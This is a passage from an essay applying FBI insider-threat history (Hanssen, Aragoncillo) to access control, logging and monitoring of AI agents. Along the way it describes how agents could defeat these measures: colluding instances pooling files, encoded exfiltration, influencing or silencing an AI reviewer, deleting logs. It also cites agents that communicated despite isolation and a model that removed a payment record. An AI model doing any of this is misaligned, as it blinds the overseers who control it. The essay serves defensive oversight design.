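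At least one test suggested that the restrictions themselves were flawed. In 1995, the FBI asked its New York office to assess ACS before the launch. The office gave an MIT intern an ordinary user's account and asked the intern to look for weaknesses. The intern opened a number of restricted files in one afternoon. That fits poorly with the commission's view that the restrictions worked when staff used them properly, and it gave the New York office good reason to distrust the system.

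### What New York kept out of the system

FBI policy required agents to upload all their case documents to ACS, but the New York office generally refused to upload certain kinds of national-security information. Its intelligence agents feared that restricted files would leak, and also that someone could read many unrestricted files together and assemble a picture that the whole FBI should not have. Staff in Washington also had doubts about ACS and often held back information about sources, but they uploaded more than New York did.

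Comparing the two offices is therefore close to a natural experiment. An FBI employee who worked on the preliminary damage assessment said that Hanssen had compromised more than fifty of the FBI's human sources and potential recruits. The Russian intelligence units in the Washington Field Office lost many of their sources and potential recruits. In New York, Hanssen endangered only two human sources. Information about both had reached ACS because New York had sent paper documents to other field offices to follow up leads, and those offices had uploaded them.

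The comparison is loose because the commission does not give the number of sources each office was running, so we cannot calculate a rate of loss. Hanssen was also based in Washington at the time and knew its programmes well, though he had worked in New York too. The two exceptions are more persuasive than the totals because both sources came to harm through the one route that New York did not control. We would expect this if keeping files out of ACS protected the rest.

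This protection made ACS less useful as the institutional memory it was supposed to be, because investigators elsewhere could not find connections to New York cases that were not in it. Counterespionage staff stopped using ACS even to ask for help with leads after they sent one to a field office and new agents there, following official policy, uploaded the information without restricting it. Some units built private databases, which the FBI's security staff did not supervise. Because staff distrusted ACS, some of the most sensitive material ended up in systems where a thief might have been even harder to notice.

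One unit at the Engineering Research Facility uploaded only a notice that a report existed, and anyone who wanted to read the report had to ask for a paper copy. Other investigators could still find out whom to ask, but the unit decided on each request. This is a good model for agents too, provided that the notice reveals little.

New York's agents broke policy because they thought the official system was too open, but staff have just as much reason to work around a system they find too closed. They might lend an AI agent their own password or copy a protected file into a shared folder. A rule that makes ordinary work impossible may therefore leave the system's owner with less control than a milder rule.

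### Limits for an AI agent

An access limit is only useful if the owner also closes off other routes to the same information. This is in some ways easier with an agent than with a person. Hanssen picked up secrets over lunch and by walking uninvited into meetings where people were discussing them. An agent learns only from its training, its tools and accounts, and the messages that people or other agents send it, so its owner can at least try to list those routes. But an agent's speed makes any permission granted by mistake more dangerous.

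The fullest official advice so far is *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate with five other cyber agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain. It tells organisations never to give an agent broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems, and to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks.

The second half of that advice will be hard to keep to. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes much of the technical guidance that American organisations follow, is already considering agents that analyse an organisation's security data and act on it. The draft concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) lists this use as a possible subject of a NIST demonstration project and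 acknowledges that such data makes it riskier.

NIST has not yet settled how to do any of this, and the paper consists largely of questions to the public. Ryan Galluzzo, who co-wrote it, gave an update at a conference in November 2026. NIST had received more than 600 formal responses, and the demonstration project was still at the planning stage, according to the announcement of his talk, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). For now, an owner has to put together a procedure from the agencies' warnings and the failures of ACS.

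Every agent needs its own account, separate from those of its users and of other agents. Mondaq's *CISA and ASD's ACSC publish joint guidance on securing agentic AI systems* lists distinct identities among the six agencies' main recommendations, along with continuous checks of each agent's identity. The agencies warn that attackers can steal an agent's secret keys when an organisation never changes them, protects them badly or shares them among several agents. Sharing an account causes problems even without an attacker, because the owner cannot narrow one agent's access without affecting the others.

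The account should also record which person the agent is working for. In one of the agencies' examples, an organisation lets an agent write anywhere in its file system so that the agent can install security updates. A malicious employee outside the IT department asks it to install an update and clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its own permissions allow this and nothing checks the employee's. Security specialists call such an agent a "confused deputy". The remedy is to let an agent do only what both it and the person instructing it have permission to do. Booth and colleagues want to link agents to specific users for similar reasons, but they leave open how to do this and whether an agent's identity should be permanent or last only as long as its task.

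**Permissions that end with the task.** Before a task starts, the owner lists the files and actions it requires, grants those, and withdraws them when the task ends. Hanssen's 1993 visit to his old section shows what can happen when access isn't withdrawn. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a similar fault in software, where some systems check an agent's permissions only at startup and keep relying on the result after circumstances change. Checking them at every request is safer.

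It is hard to know in advance what access a task requires. People use agents because agents can work out for themselves how to reach a goal, and Booth and colleagues ask, without offering an answer, how anyone can establish least privilege for an agent whose actions are not fully predictable. A workable approach is to start with a small set of permissions and let the agent request more, giving a reason, from a person or a separate system that it does not control. This takes time, and someone who receives a hundred requests a day will soon approve them without reading. The owner can reduce the number of requests by adding to the starting set the permissions that a type of task nearly always needs.

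If an agent keeps notes or memory between tasks, it still has whatever it recorded from earlier files after its permission to read them expires. The owner should either clear those records between tasks or count their contents as part of what the agent can reach.

**Closed defaults.** No AI agent should be able to read a new file until someone has given it access. In the FBI's ACS, most types of case were open by default, so an FBI agent who did not understand the system exposed information without noticing. With a closed default, the same misunderstanding blocks a task, and someone will usually complain, which makes the mistake visible. The drawback is that work is interrupted more often.

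Overrides also need limits. In 2003, the inspector general recommended that the FBI make sure nobody could use an override to reach restricted information improperly. For agents, this means that an override should cover only particular files for a short time. The agent should not be able to trigger it alone, and a general category such as "administrator" should not be enough to trigger it either. A coordinating agent that assigns work to others is a poor candidate for a headquarters-style exemption, because it may only need to know that a file exists and which agent is working on it, not to open it.

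A restriction on information should apply everywhere that information appears. Protecting a contract in one folder achieves little if the agent can find it in an email attachment, a backup, or another agent's summary. Titles and descriptions need checking too, given what Hanssen learned from the Attributes field. New York's experiment with the intern suggests an inexpensive test. Before the agent starts work, a person signs on with exactly the same permissions and spends an afternoon trying to find things the agent should not see.

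**A check on combinations.** There is no official solution yet to New York's worry that harmless files can become revealing when combined. Suppose one file lists the dates when an anonymous source met an FBI officer, and another lists the travel dates of everyone at a foreign embassy. Neither file identifies the source, but someone with both might be able to. Booth and colleagues ask how to judge the sensitivity of data once an agent has combined it, and how to tell whether a user may see the combined answer.

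Nobody can check every combination of files, because 10,000 files make almost 50 million pairs alone. An owner can instead set rules for categories, such as that no agent may hold both meeting records and travel records. People have always been able to make connections between files, but they have to find time to read them and happen to remember the right detail. An agent can compare thousands of documents in one task, so the danger that New York saw in ACS is greater with agents.

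### When the insiders share what they have

The steps so far limit one agent at a time, but the six agencies also warn about connections between agents. If one agent fully trusts another, a fault or an attack that affects the second can spread to the first, and poor separation between their working environments makes this easier. The Australian Signals Directorate's advice on using agents for cyber defence similarly includes isolating agents and strictly controlling how systems interact, according to GovTech Review's *ASD urges care in the adoption of agentic AI for cyber defence*.

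Suppose an organisation has 10,000 files and lets each agent open only the 50 that its task requires. An untrustworthy agent could then expose only those 50 files, or 0.5% of the total, whereas without the limit it could expose them all.

Now suppose that the organisation runs 200 instances (running copies) of the same model, each with access to its own random set of 50 of the 10,000 files. The instances share the same weights, the numbers that a model acquires in training and that determine its behaviour, so if one instance is untrustworthy, the others probably are too. The chance that a particular file is missing from one instance's set is 0.995, so the chance that it is missing from all 200 sets is 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 0.367. If the instances pool their files, they can expose about 63.3% of the total, or about 6,300 files.

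If *k* instances can each reach *m* random files out of *N*, the expected number of files they can expose together is *N*(1 − (1 − *m*/*N*)^*k*). With 10,000 files and 50 per instance, the total grows more slowly as instances are added, because their sets overlap more.

| Instances that pool their files | Files exposed, out of 10,000 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50 |
| 10 | about 490 |
| 50 | about 2,200 |
| 100 | about 3,900 |
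| 200 | about 6,300 |
| 500 | about 9,200 |

Pooling undermines the check on combinations even more. If someone needs two particular files to work out a secret, the chance that a given instance has both is about 1 in 41,000. The chance that at least one of 200 isolated instances has both is still only about 0.5%. If the 200 instances pool their files, the chance that they have both rises to about 40%.

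Human organisations less often face many insiders betraying them together, because one employee's treachery is weak evidence of another's. Suppose, for illustration, that each of 200 employees has an independent 1% chance of being a spy, and that each can open 50 random files. There is an 87% chance of at least one spy, and the average loss is about 100 files. Now replace the employees with 200 instances of one model that has a 1% chance of being untrustworthy. There is a 99% chance that nothing leaks, and the average loss is lower, at about 63 files, but in the remaining case the organisation loses 6,300 files at once. Compartments are good at limiting the damage from a single betrayal, but much worse at containing insiders whose loyalties are correlated, meaning that they tend to fail together.

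An owner who tries to stop the instances from communicating cannot assume that this will work. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), a report for the evaluation organisation METR, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt found that roughly 1,200 agents in the OpenAI incident of July 2026 had communicated with one another although they were supposed to be isolated.

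Even perfect isolation between agents would not be enough. If each instance can send its 50 files to the same outsider, the outsider can combine them. Moscow could combine reports this way in 1985, when Ames and Hanssen separately named some of the same sources, each confirming the other. An owner therefore has to control what each agent can send out, as well as what it can read and which other agents it can reach.

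How much the instances can expose also depends on how the owner divides up the files, since real tasks do not draw files at random. If all 200 instances are working on one job and need the same 50 files, they can expose only those 50, even by pooling their access. If the owner instead gives each instance a different 50 files with no overlap, together they can expose all 10,000. This looks like stricter compartmentalization and is ideal against a lone traitor, but it is the worst possible division if all of a model's instances defect.

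The limit should apply to each model as well as to each instance. The organisation could divide its files into ten blocks of 1,000 and confine each model to one block. One untrustworthy model could then expose at most 1,000 files, however many instances the organisation ran. However, the organisation would need several models, some of them probably weaker than the best one available, or would have to leave some blocks to human staff. It is also uncertain whether different models would fail independently, since developers may train them on much the same text. The cap would work without keeping the instances apart, as long as the organisation knew which model each account belonged to and added up what all of that model's instances could open between them.

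## Recording access and reviewing the records

Even under tight limits, insiders need some access to do their work, so someone also has to check how they use it. Justice Department rules required ACS to have an audit function, and it recorded what Hanssen did. But the FBI read a user's records only after an allegation, and nobody had made one about Hanssen's searches. His records went unread until the FBI had learned from another source that he was a spy.

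### What was in Hanssen's log

According to the Commission for the Review of FBI Security Programs, FBI staff who eventually went through the records found thousands of files that Hanssen had downloaded or kept on his screen long enough to read or print. Some of his searches would have looked odd to anyone. He searched more than twenty times for members of the Clinton family, who were then in the White House, and at least once for Louis Freeh, the FBI's director. He also checked repeatedly whether the FBI was investigating him. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General (DOJ OIG) concluded that an audit would have identified him as someone worth investigating.

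Even a light audit would probably have been enough to catch Hanssen. According to the inspectors, he made thousands of searches for secrets he had no need to know. Suppose he made only 1,000, and a reviewer had read a random 1% of all FBI searches. The reviewer would have seen about ten of his improper searches, and the chance of seeing none would have been 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. The reviewer would still have had to recognise them as improper. Sampling works this well only because Hanssen made so many improper searches. If an AI agent does all its harm in one session, a random 1% sample of sessions has a 99% chance of missing it.

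Hanssen told the commission that he would probably not have made such searches if the FBI had been monitoring its computers, and that this "may have prevented the disclosure of things". Even if he was telling the truth, he might have gone back to paper. He had spied for years before ACS existed, and had walked out of FBI offices with original, numbered Top Secret documents.

An access log also can't show what a spy passed on. The commission could not say how many of the files Hanssen opened had reached the Russians. But a log does let investigators list everyone who could have known a betrayed secret. The FBI needed such a list in late 1986, when it learned that Moscow had arrested Motorin and Martynov, the two KGB officers whom both Ames and Hanssen had betrayed. Its six-person task force found that document controls were too poor to establish who in the FBI had had access to the two cases,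 so the FBI investigated none of the employees who had known about them. In September 1987 the task force reported no evidence of a Soviet spy in the FBI, although it had not worked out how the FBI had lost the two men.

### What the inspectors asked for

In 2003 the inspector general recommended an audit programme to detect unauthorised access to sensitive cases and report it in real time. A second programme would look for employees using FBI computers to find out whether they were under investigation. The inspector general also recommended that the FBI enforce need-to-know restrictions on its computers.

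In *Enhancements to the FBI's Internal Security*, Senser (2002), who ran the FBI's new Security Division, described the FBI's existing stopgap to the Senate. Agents already met their supervisors every 90 days to discuss progress on their cases, and Freeh had ordered that for the most sensitive cases they also review a report of everyone who had looked at the files. The agent in charge of the case then had to resolve any access that seemed unexplained. Senser called this an excellent start but inadequate. ACS had been able to produce such reports since its launch, but few users knew about them or understood how to get them, so the FBI's programmers had written a simpler tool that was about to go into use.

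The inspectors had two objections. The scheme relied on case agents instead of an independent auditor, and it worked only in retrospect.

As reviewers, case agents have the advantage of knowing who is working on the case, but each sees only one case. Hanssen browsed across the whole system, so any single case agent might have noticed only one unfamiliar name from headquarters, with a plausible job title. A search that finds nothing opens no file, so it would presumably not appear in any case's report. An auditor who read the records user by user would have seen both the browsing and the failed searches. The case agent may also be the spy, and would then be reviewing their own access.

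The 90-day review cycle was slow even for monitoring people. If misuse is equally likely on any day, an average of 45 days passes before anyone reviews the record of it.

It is not entirely clear what immediate warning ACS could give. The commission described notices sent to case agents when outsiders tried to access certain restricted cases, but a year later the inspectors wrote that case agents got no such notice in real time. Perhaps the notices arrived late, or the two reports covered different files. Either way, much of what Hanssen read was unrestricted, so an alarm on restricted files would have missed it.

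The FBI replied in July 2003 that technical changes to ACS "would not be a smart business decision", because delivery of a replacement called Virtual Case File was due to begin that December. The FBI abandoned the replacement in January 2005, by which time another insider was using ACS.

### Leandro Aragoncillo

Aragoncillo, a former Marine, joined the FBI in July 2004 as an intelligence analyst at a technology centre in Fort Monmouth, New Jersey. He had spent almost three years on the vice president's staff and had already passed classified documents from that job to Philippine politicians and officials. The analysts in his group worked on terrorism, but by September, according to the DOJ OIG's 2007 follow-up, he was using ACS to collect material on the Philippines, where he was born.

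On 5 November 2004 a colleague walked past his desk and saw the results of an ACS search with the words "Philippines" and "corruption" highlighted. She reported it to the centre's security officer the same day. The officer wrote in his note of the meeting that she felt she should tell someone because everyone had become more careful since the Hanssen case.

The security officer doubted there was a problem. Aragoncillo's screen faced the room, and the officer did not believe anyone would look at improper material so publicly. He also thought Aragoncillo had probably had access to more information at the White House. He promised to monitor the situation, and did so by walking through the office a couple of times. The colleague remembered him telling her that an audit log could show what Aragoncillo had been reading, but he told the inspectors he had never considered using it.

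A second warning came in March 2005 from outside the FBI. Immigration officers had arrested a former Philippine police official, Michael Ray Aquino, for overstaying his visa, and Aragoncillo had turned up at a meeting about the case and shown his FBI identification. The centre alerted the Security Division at headquarters and warned that he might be searching databases for foreign officials. Its staff believed they needed headquarters' approval to run an audit. Headquarters told them to take no action until investigators contacted them, then referred the case elsewhere as possible misconduct unrelated to security. The security officer had helped write the alert, but he did not connect it with the November report for another three months.

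The head of the centre learned of that report on 23 June and recommended an audit the next day, writing that "it seems like we dropped the ball on this in a big way". By 6 July he had the results of a first audit, which covered only March. It showed searches outside Aragoncillo's duties, including regular searches for his own name. A second audit, run on 8 July, covered the period since 21 April and found that Aragoncillo had downloaded or printed 106 documents unrelated to his work. He had viewed many times that number. The FBI opened an espionage investigation on 13 July and arrested him in September.

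The criminal complaint gives slightly different figures. According to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General's summary, he downloaded and printed 101 sensitive documents over three and a half months, 37 of them classified Secret. He pleaded guilty and received ten years in prison.

All 106 documents in the July audit date from after the colleague's report and after headquarters had received the warning about his searches. Reading the log in November might not have stopped him altogether, but he had been misusing ACS for more than a month by then, so the log already contained evidence of it. When someone finally suggested an audit, the first results arrived in less than two weeks.

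One reform seems to have worked. The colleague knew that the search was suspicious and whom to tell, and told him within hours. The inspectors also found that the FBI had made "considerable progress" on computer security, though it classified the details of its new monitoring. Whatever monitoring was in place in 2004 and 2005, Aragoncillo searched ACS for improper material every day without triggering it. This is a single case, and a biased one, because an insider whom a routine audit stops early rarely becomes the subject of a public report. Still, nobody in authority asked for the log for eight months, although the FBI now had one, along with a trained security officer and two specific warnings.

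Anyone running AI agents can avoid this failure with little effort. Every report about an agent should lead someone to read its log, without needing approval. The security officer seems to have treated an audit as an accusation that required stronger suspicion, when it makes more sense as a way to find out whether the suspicion has any basis. His reasons for trusting Aragoncillo also have equivalents for agents, such as a well-known developer, good test results, or work done in plain view.

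### Monitoring across the government

The FBI's general network security was also weak, and the GAO, Congress's audit office, found that it was still poor in 2007. Route Fifty's *Audit* (2007) listed logging, auditing or monitoring of security events among the controls at issue.

No rule covered the whole government until October 2011, when President Barack Obama issued an order after Chelsea Manning had copied a huge number of classified files. *Executive Order 13587* (2011) covers every agency that operates or uses classified computer networks, and their contractors. Each agency must appoint a senior official to oversee the sharing and protection of classified information, and must run a programme to detect and prevent insider threats. The order also set up a task force, led by the attorney general and the director of national intelligence, to write binding minimum standards within a year.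 The order lists "user audits and monitoring" among the methods to include. It also bars those who carry it out from trying to deter or detect lawful whistleblowing. Owners of AI agents need a similar exception, so that an agent doesn't trigger an alarm by reporting a problem through an approved channel.

The White House sent agencies the standards with its *National Insider Threat Policy and Minimum Standards* (2012), a memorandum dated 21 November, about six weeks after the order's deadline. The standards required agencies to monitor and audit what users did on classified networks, according to *Insider Threat Overlays* (2019) from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the American intelligence agencies. This practice, usually called user activity monitoring, follows a person across a whole network, whereas the ACS log covered one system.

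A later table of the standards from ODNI (2021) shows how agencies were to build up their network monitoring. An agency starts by monitoring at least one classified network and then extends this to all of them, either itself or through an agreement with someone else. It must have every cleared employee sign an agreement, and display banners warning users that the networks are monitored. It also needs rules on who may see the monitoring methods and results.

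It is much harder to find out how well this works. The 2011 order requires agencies to assess themselves every year and lets the task force check them independently, but both assessments measure compliance, and an agency can comply fully by monitoring all its networks and still miss a spy. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Insider Threat Guide* (2024) states that agencies with mature programmes are better placed to stop insiders before they do serious harm. This is plausible, but it is an official judgement rather than a measurement, and the leaks by Edward Snowden and Jack Teixeira both came after the standards. Nobody can calculate a true detection rate without knowing how many insiders the monitoring has missed.

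The owner of AI agents is better off here because they can run the same agent many times, plant known misconduct in the records and count how often the reviewers notice it.

### What to record, and where to keep it

Each record below would help answer a question that was hard to answer in the Hanssen or Aragoncillo inquiries, or one that AI agents make newly important.

| What to record | What it helps to establish |
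|---|---|
| The model, version, instance, task and person who assigned it | Whether an action fits the job, and which other instances may share the fault |
| Every search, including searches that find nothing | What the agent is looking for, even if it opens no file |
| The search results and summaries the agent sees | What it learned without opening a file |
| Every file it opens or changes, and every refused request | Who could have known a secret that later leaks |
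| Every permission or override that someone grants | How the agent came to have the access |
| Everything it sends out, and where | What it passed on, as opposed to what it read |

Agents are easiest to monitor when they pass information on, which is the last row. Aragoncillo passed on information by hand, email, fax and telephone, so no computer log could have covered all of it. An agent has to send its data through connections that the owner can record. A reviewer can then compare what the agent read with what it sent, though this is harder if the agent paraphrases or encodes the material.

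The owner should also keep the instructions the agent received and any reasoning it wrote while working. Both help a reviewer tell a mistake from a deliberate act. The reasoning is weaker evidence than the agent's actions, because a model's stated reasons can be a poor guide to why it acted.

The agent must not be able to edit or delete the log. In the example from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, an agent erased firewall logs because its permissions allowed it to. In one of the simulations by Lynch and colleagues, GPT-5.5 removed the record of a payment. It is safest for a separate system to write the log as requests pass through it, so that the owner doesn't depend on the agent to report its own actions. No account that an agent uses should have permission to alter earlier entries, and neither should the people who run the agents, since one of them may want to hide a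 mistake.

If a log contains the full text of everything 200 agents have read, anyone who can open it can read all of that text in one place, which defeats the access limits on the agents. Recording a reference to each file, along with a fingerprint (a short code that changes if the file does), avoids most of this copying. But someone must then keep the old versions of files so that a reviewer can see what the agent saw. ODNI's requirement to restrict access to monitoring results is especially important here, and it should cover any AI system that reads the log.

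### A thousand alerts a day

People can't read everything a large group of agents does, so software has to pick out suspicious sessions. Suppose an organisation's agents run a million sessions a day, of which 10 are harmful. If the software catches 90% of the harmful sessions and raises a false alarm on 0.1% of the others, it will flag about 1,000 harmless sessions a day along with 9 harmful ones.

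It will flag 9 of the 10 harmful sessions and about 1,000 (0.1%) of the other 999,990. The reviewers therefore get about 1,009 alerts a day, fewer than 1 in 100 of them real. At ten minutes per alert, reading them would take 168 hours, or 21 people working eight hours each without a break. They would spend nearly all their time finding nothing wrong, and after a few weeks they would probably start to dismiss alerts too quickly.

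The problem is the low base rate, the share of real offenders among everyone checked. If *b* is the base rate, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, the share of alerts that are real is *bd* / (*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*). For half the alerts in this example to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.0009%, or roughly one false alarm per 111,000 harmless sessions.

Another way to improve the odds is to look mainly where harm is likely. Suppose that only 10,000 of the million sessions involve sensitive files or powerful tools, and that these include 9 of the 10 harmful ones. If the software checks only those sessions, it produces about 18 alerts a day, 8 of them real, but it misses the tenth harmful session. Tight access limits make this possible, because an owner who gives every agent access to everything has no small group of risky sessions to check.

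Another option is to send each alert to a second reviewer. The last row of the table shows the result if that reviewer keeps 90% of the true alerts and throws out 99% of the false ones.

| Arrangement | True alerts a day | False alerts a day | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check every session | 9 | about 1,000 | 0.9% |
| Same, with a false-alarm rate of 0.01% | 9 | about 100 | 8% |
| Check only the 10,000 riskiest sessions | about 8 | about 10 | 45% |
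| Check every session, then use a second reviewer | about 8 | about 10 | 45% |

Unlike human staff, AI agents can be copies of one model. If all 10 harmful sessions come from the same untrustworthy model, catching one gives the owner grounds to suspect the rest. Software that caught each harmful session only 20% of the time would have about an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of catching at least one of the ten, assuming its misses were independent. The owner could therefore make the alarm much less sensitive, to get far fewer false alerts, and still learn within a day or two that the model was dangerous. But the other harmful sessions would go ahead in the meantime, so this approach suits harm that builds up gradually, not a single disastrous act.

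An organization also needs to decide in advance what counts as a true alert. Many alerts will come from honest mistakes, as most of Google DeepMind's did. If a reviewer closes these as false alarms because the agent meant no harm, the owner may never fix the faults that caused them.

### How fast someone has to respond

If an agent misuses files at a steady rate, the loss is roughly that rate multiplied by the time until someone stops it. Aragoncillo's rate in the July audit works out to between one and two documents a day, so an auditor who looked once a week would have caught him within about ten documents. An agent that copies one file a second would take 106 documents in under two minutes, and 1,800 if no one stopped it for half an hour.

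The owner can reduce either number. Capping the agent at 60 new files an hour would cut the half-hour loss to 30 files and would not affect most tasks. The cap is crude, but it gives people time to respond and doesn't depend on anyone recognising the misuse.

For some actions, a review afterwards is too late. If an agent is about to delete a database, send a large file outside the organisation or change its own permissions, the system should hold the action until someone approves it. For ordinary reading, the system can usually let the agent continue and pause it if an alert comes in.

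Pausing an agent is much easier to justify than suspending an employee. In the example above, automatically pausing every flagged session would interrupt about 1,000 harmless sessions a day, or one in a thousand. Many organisations could accept that if the pauses were short, which would require enough reviewers. An owner under pressure might start letting paused sessions resume automatically after a few minutes, and an alert would then do little more than delay the session.

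The FBI's experience suggests that both the person who assigned the task and an independent reviewer should see the alert. The person who assigned the task can say whether it required those files. The reviewer can see what the same agent, or other instances of its model, did elsewhere, and must have the authority to stop them. Both should be able to open the log without permission from headquarters.

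### When the reviewer is also an AI

An AI reviewer can read every session as it happens, which no FBI auditor could have done with ACS. It can also compare an agent's actions with its instructions. A simple rule might flag any search for "Philippines", including those by analysts who work on the Philippines. An AI reviewer could consider that Aragoncillo's group worked on terrorism and that nobody had asked him about Philippine corruption. His colleague made roughly the same comparison when she glanced at his screen.

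The owner has to trust whoever reviews the agent's records. If the reviewer is another instance of the same model, it may be untrustworthy for the same reason as the agent, and a dishonest reviewer can do great damage just by staying silent. The CIA was in this position when Ames ran its Soviet counterintelligence branch. Even an honest copy may be convinced by the same bad argument that convinced the agent. The reviewer also has to read text that the agent wrote, which gives the agent a chance to influence it.

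The second reviewer in the table above has a similar problem. The calculation assumes that its mistakes are independent of the first reviewer's. If both reviewers are the same model, the second may confirm most of the first one's false alarms and so add little. A model from another developer is a better choice, though it may share some of the same faults. Simple rules that don't involve a model, such as an alarm on any attempt to change the log, are worth keeping for the same reason.

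People can check some of the reviewer's work, but random checks are better at finding false alarms than missed harm. In the example, the software misses one harmful session a day among the roughly 999,000 it does not flag. Someone who reads 1,000 of those has a 0.1% chance of finding it. A more practical test is to add harmless imitations of misconduct to the reviewer's queue and count how many it catches. If it catches 180 out of 200, its detection rate for that kind of misconduct is about 90%, give or take four percentage points. The rate may be much lower for kinds that nobody thought to imitate.

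A company could truthfully say that it monitors everything its agents do even if its reviewer misses a great deal. To judge the monitoring, an outsider would also need to know its detection and false-alarm rates, and how long a serious alert waits before someone with the power to stop the agent reads it.

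## Keeping the investigation out of the suspect's sight

For three and a half years, Hanssen searched ACS, the FBI's case database, to check whether anyone suspected him, and in 1999 he found the investigation into his own spying. ACS kept a record of his searches, but the FBI did not read it.

### What Hanssen searched for

According to the Commission for the Review of FBI Security Programs, Hanssen searched for his own name in several spellings, his home address, the word "espionage", the code names of espionage cases and the names of FBI agents on the squads that ran them. Before leaving a package at a drop site, he also checked whether the FBI had identified the site and went through administrative files in case someone had set aside people or equipment to watch it.

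The earliest of these searches that the FBI has made public was on 25 July 1997, when Hanssen searched for his surname alone. An alert that day would have reached the FBI two years before he wrote to the KGB again, and so before he sold anything he had found in ACS. The published list covers searches on about 35 days. He often limited a search for "dead drop" to the last few weeks or months, which suggests he had seen the older results and wanted only new ones. In August 1999 he searched for closed-circuit cameras in Virginia and for the name of a park near his home where he exchanged packages with the Russians.

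Hanssen had also monitored the inquiry into his failed approach to a Russian officer in 1993. The Russians had complained that the man who approached the officer in a garage called himself a disaffected FBI agent, so the inquiry could have led to Hanssen. The commission says he followed it on ACS, but ACS did not exist until 1995, so he either began on an older system or caught up with the case later.

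Hanssen made his most important find in the spring of 1999. The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Performance in Deterring, Detecting, and Investigating* (2003) describes how he came across the investigation, which was then aimed at a CIA officer. The FBI had meant to keep the investigation's papers out of ACS because so many people distrusted the system, but staff uploaded many of them anyway, through poor training, mistakes and a lack of concern for secrecy. Hanssen learned the CIA officer's name within a day.

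Hanssen also read in the file that the FBI had removed its surveillance devices from the CIA officer's home, and he noticed that nobody had added any documents since. He concluded that the FBI had closed the case and might now look elsewhere, possibly at him. The commission writes as though he was right. The inspector general's account makes that doubtful, because prosecutors were still reviewing the case against the officer when the FBI identified Hanssen in late 2000. The file may have lacked new documents only because staff had stopped uploading them.

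The FBI concealed its investigation of Hanssen himself better. On 13 January 2001 he started a headquarters computer-security job that the FBI had created to keep him close. He ran more searches on 16, 19 and 22 January, but the commission saw no sign that he learned of the case against him. He later claimed he had suspected a tracking device in his car, but he still went to the drop site where the FBI arrested him, perhaps because the empty search results had reassured him.

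### Why these files needed the most protection

A stolen investigation file can do more harm than an ordinary case file, which usually exposes one case, because it can help the spy keep stealing and help other spies too. After Hanssen told the KGB that the FBI was investigating the diplomat Felix Bloch, Bloch's Soviet handlers warned him and he avoided prosecution. In his last period of spying, Hanssen mailed the Russians a disk and a letter with the names of several more people under investigation. He also used ACS to work out how to stop the FBI intercepting his mail to them. The commission called this scheme clever but did not explain it.

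Oversight records therefore need tighter protection than the work they oversee. Strict labels are not enough, since Hanssen sold a review of Soviet penetration of American intelligence whose cover sheet required "the utmost caution" and a strict need to know. The molehunt papers had even less protection, because FBI policy was to upload everything and their safety depended on each person knowing they were an exception.

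A suspect who learns of an investigation may stop doing harm for a while, but also knows when to hide. Knowing about a hunt may have helped to stop Hanssen in 1991, but he kept his job and could start again later.

### Silent hits and empty searches

An ordinary refusal can reveal an investigation. If Hanssen had searched for his name and ACS had replied that the file was restricted, he would have learned that a file existed. For certain restricted files, ACS avoided this by showing the searcher nothing and sending the case agent a notice, which the FBI called a "silent hit".

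ACS already had this feature before Hanssen's arrest, but two gaps mattered in his case. The feature protected only files that someone had restricted, and the molehunt papers were not restricted. It also worked only if there was a file to protect. The FBI had no investigation of Hanssen until late 2000, so before then his repeated searches for his own name could not trigger a silent hit on one.

The inspector general's 2003 recommendation to audit for self-searches addressed the second gap. The audit examines the search itself, so it works even if the search finds nothing. The employer can build the watch list from personnel files, which contain each employee's name, address and relatives. The list could not have included everything Hanssen typed, because nobody could have added the park without already knowing that it was a drop site.

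Whether the FBI built this programme is not publicly known. The DOJ OIG found in 2007 that the FBI had taken "sensible steps" against some of the weaknesses Hanssen had used. Leandro Aragoncillo's case is not encouraging, because he searched for his own name in March 2005, nineteen months after the recommendation, without triggering an alert.

His case also bears on how much secrecy such a control needs, because announcing the idea evidently did not deter every insider. The recommendation appeared in a public document a year before he joined the FBI, so he could have read that investigators wanted to watch for this, yet he did it anyway. He may never have seen the document, or may have guessed that nobody had acted on it.

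Someone who searches for their own name is not necessarily a spy. According to the Department of Justice, FBI agent Nada Prouty searched ACS without authorisation in September 2000 for her own name, her sister's and that of the man her sister had married the month before. In 2003 she obtained information from a Hezbollah investigation to which she was not assigned. She later worked for the CIA and pleaded guilty to an illegal computer search. But ABA Journal's *CIA Officer’s Plea Raises Security Questions* cites officials who saw no indication that she had passed secrets to Hezbollah or similar groups. These three cases cannot show how often people who search for themselves are spies, because the public hears about a self-search only when something else has gone wrong. They do suggest treating a self-search as a reason to ask questions promptly, not as proof of espionage.

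### Who should stay out of the investigation

Recusal means keeping people out of a matter in which they have a personal stake. In a spy hunt, it is meant to keep the spy from helping to run the investigation. The inspectors also found that, in both the Ames and Hanssen cases, some supervisors had avoided influencing an investigation because they feared they might be suspects themselves. When an honest manager stays silent for this reason, a mistaken investigation goes unchallenged.

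The FBI told the inspectors it believed it already had recusal rules but had never written them down. It adopted a formal policy on 1 October 2003. The policy bars employees from taking part in an investigation in which they are suspects, and sets out how to keep them from learning about it. It also has a procedure for letting a possible suspect into the investigation when their help is needed. The first version covered anyone with "an interest in the outcome", which the inspectors found too vague, so the FBI changed this to people whom supervisors judge to have a close personal relationship with a suspect.

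Recusing only one person from the investigation alerts them that they are under suspicion. It is safer to exclude everyone who had access to the lost secrets and then admit individuals as needed.

An owner of AI agents can use the same approach, but has to decide which models are closely related to the suspect. Other instances of the same model clearly are. Versions that the developer has trained further for special jobs probably are too, and perhaps so are successors that learned from the model's output. None of them should search, summarise or translate the investigation's papers. In an office where one model handles the email, takes notes in meetings and runs the search engine, investigators will need a different model or will have to do more of the work themselves.

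### Keeping oversight records away from agents

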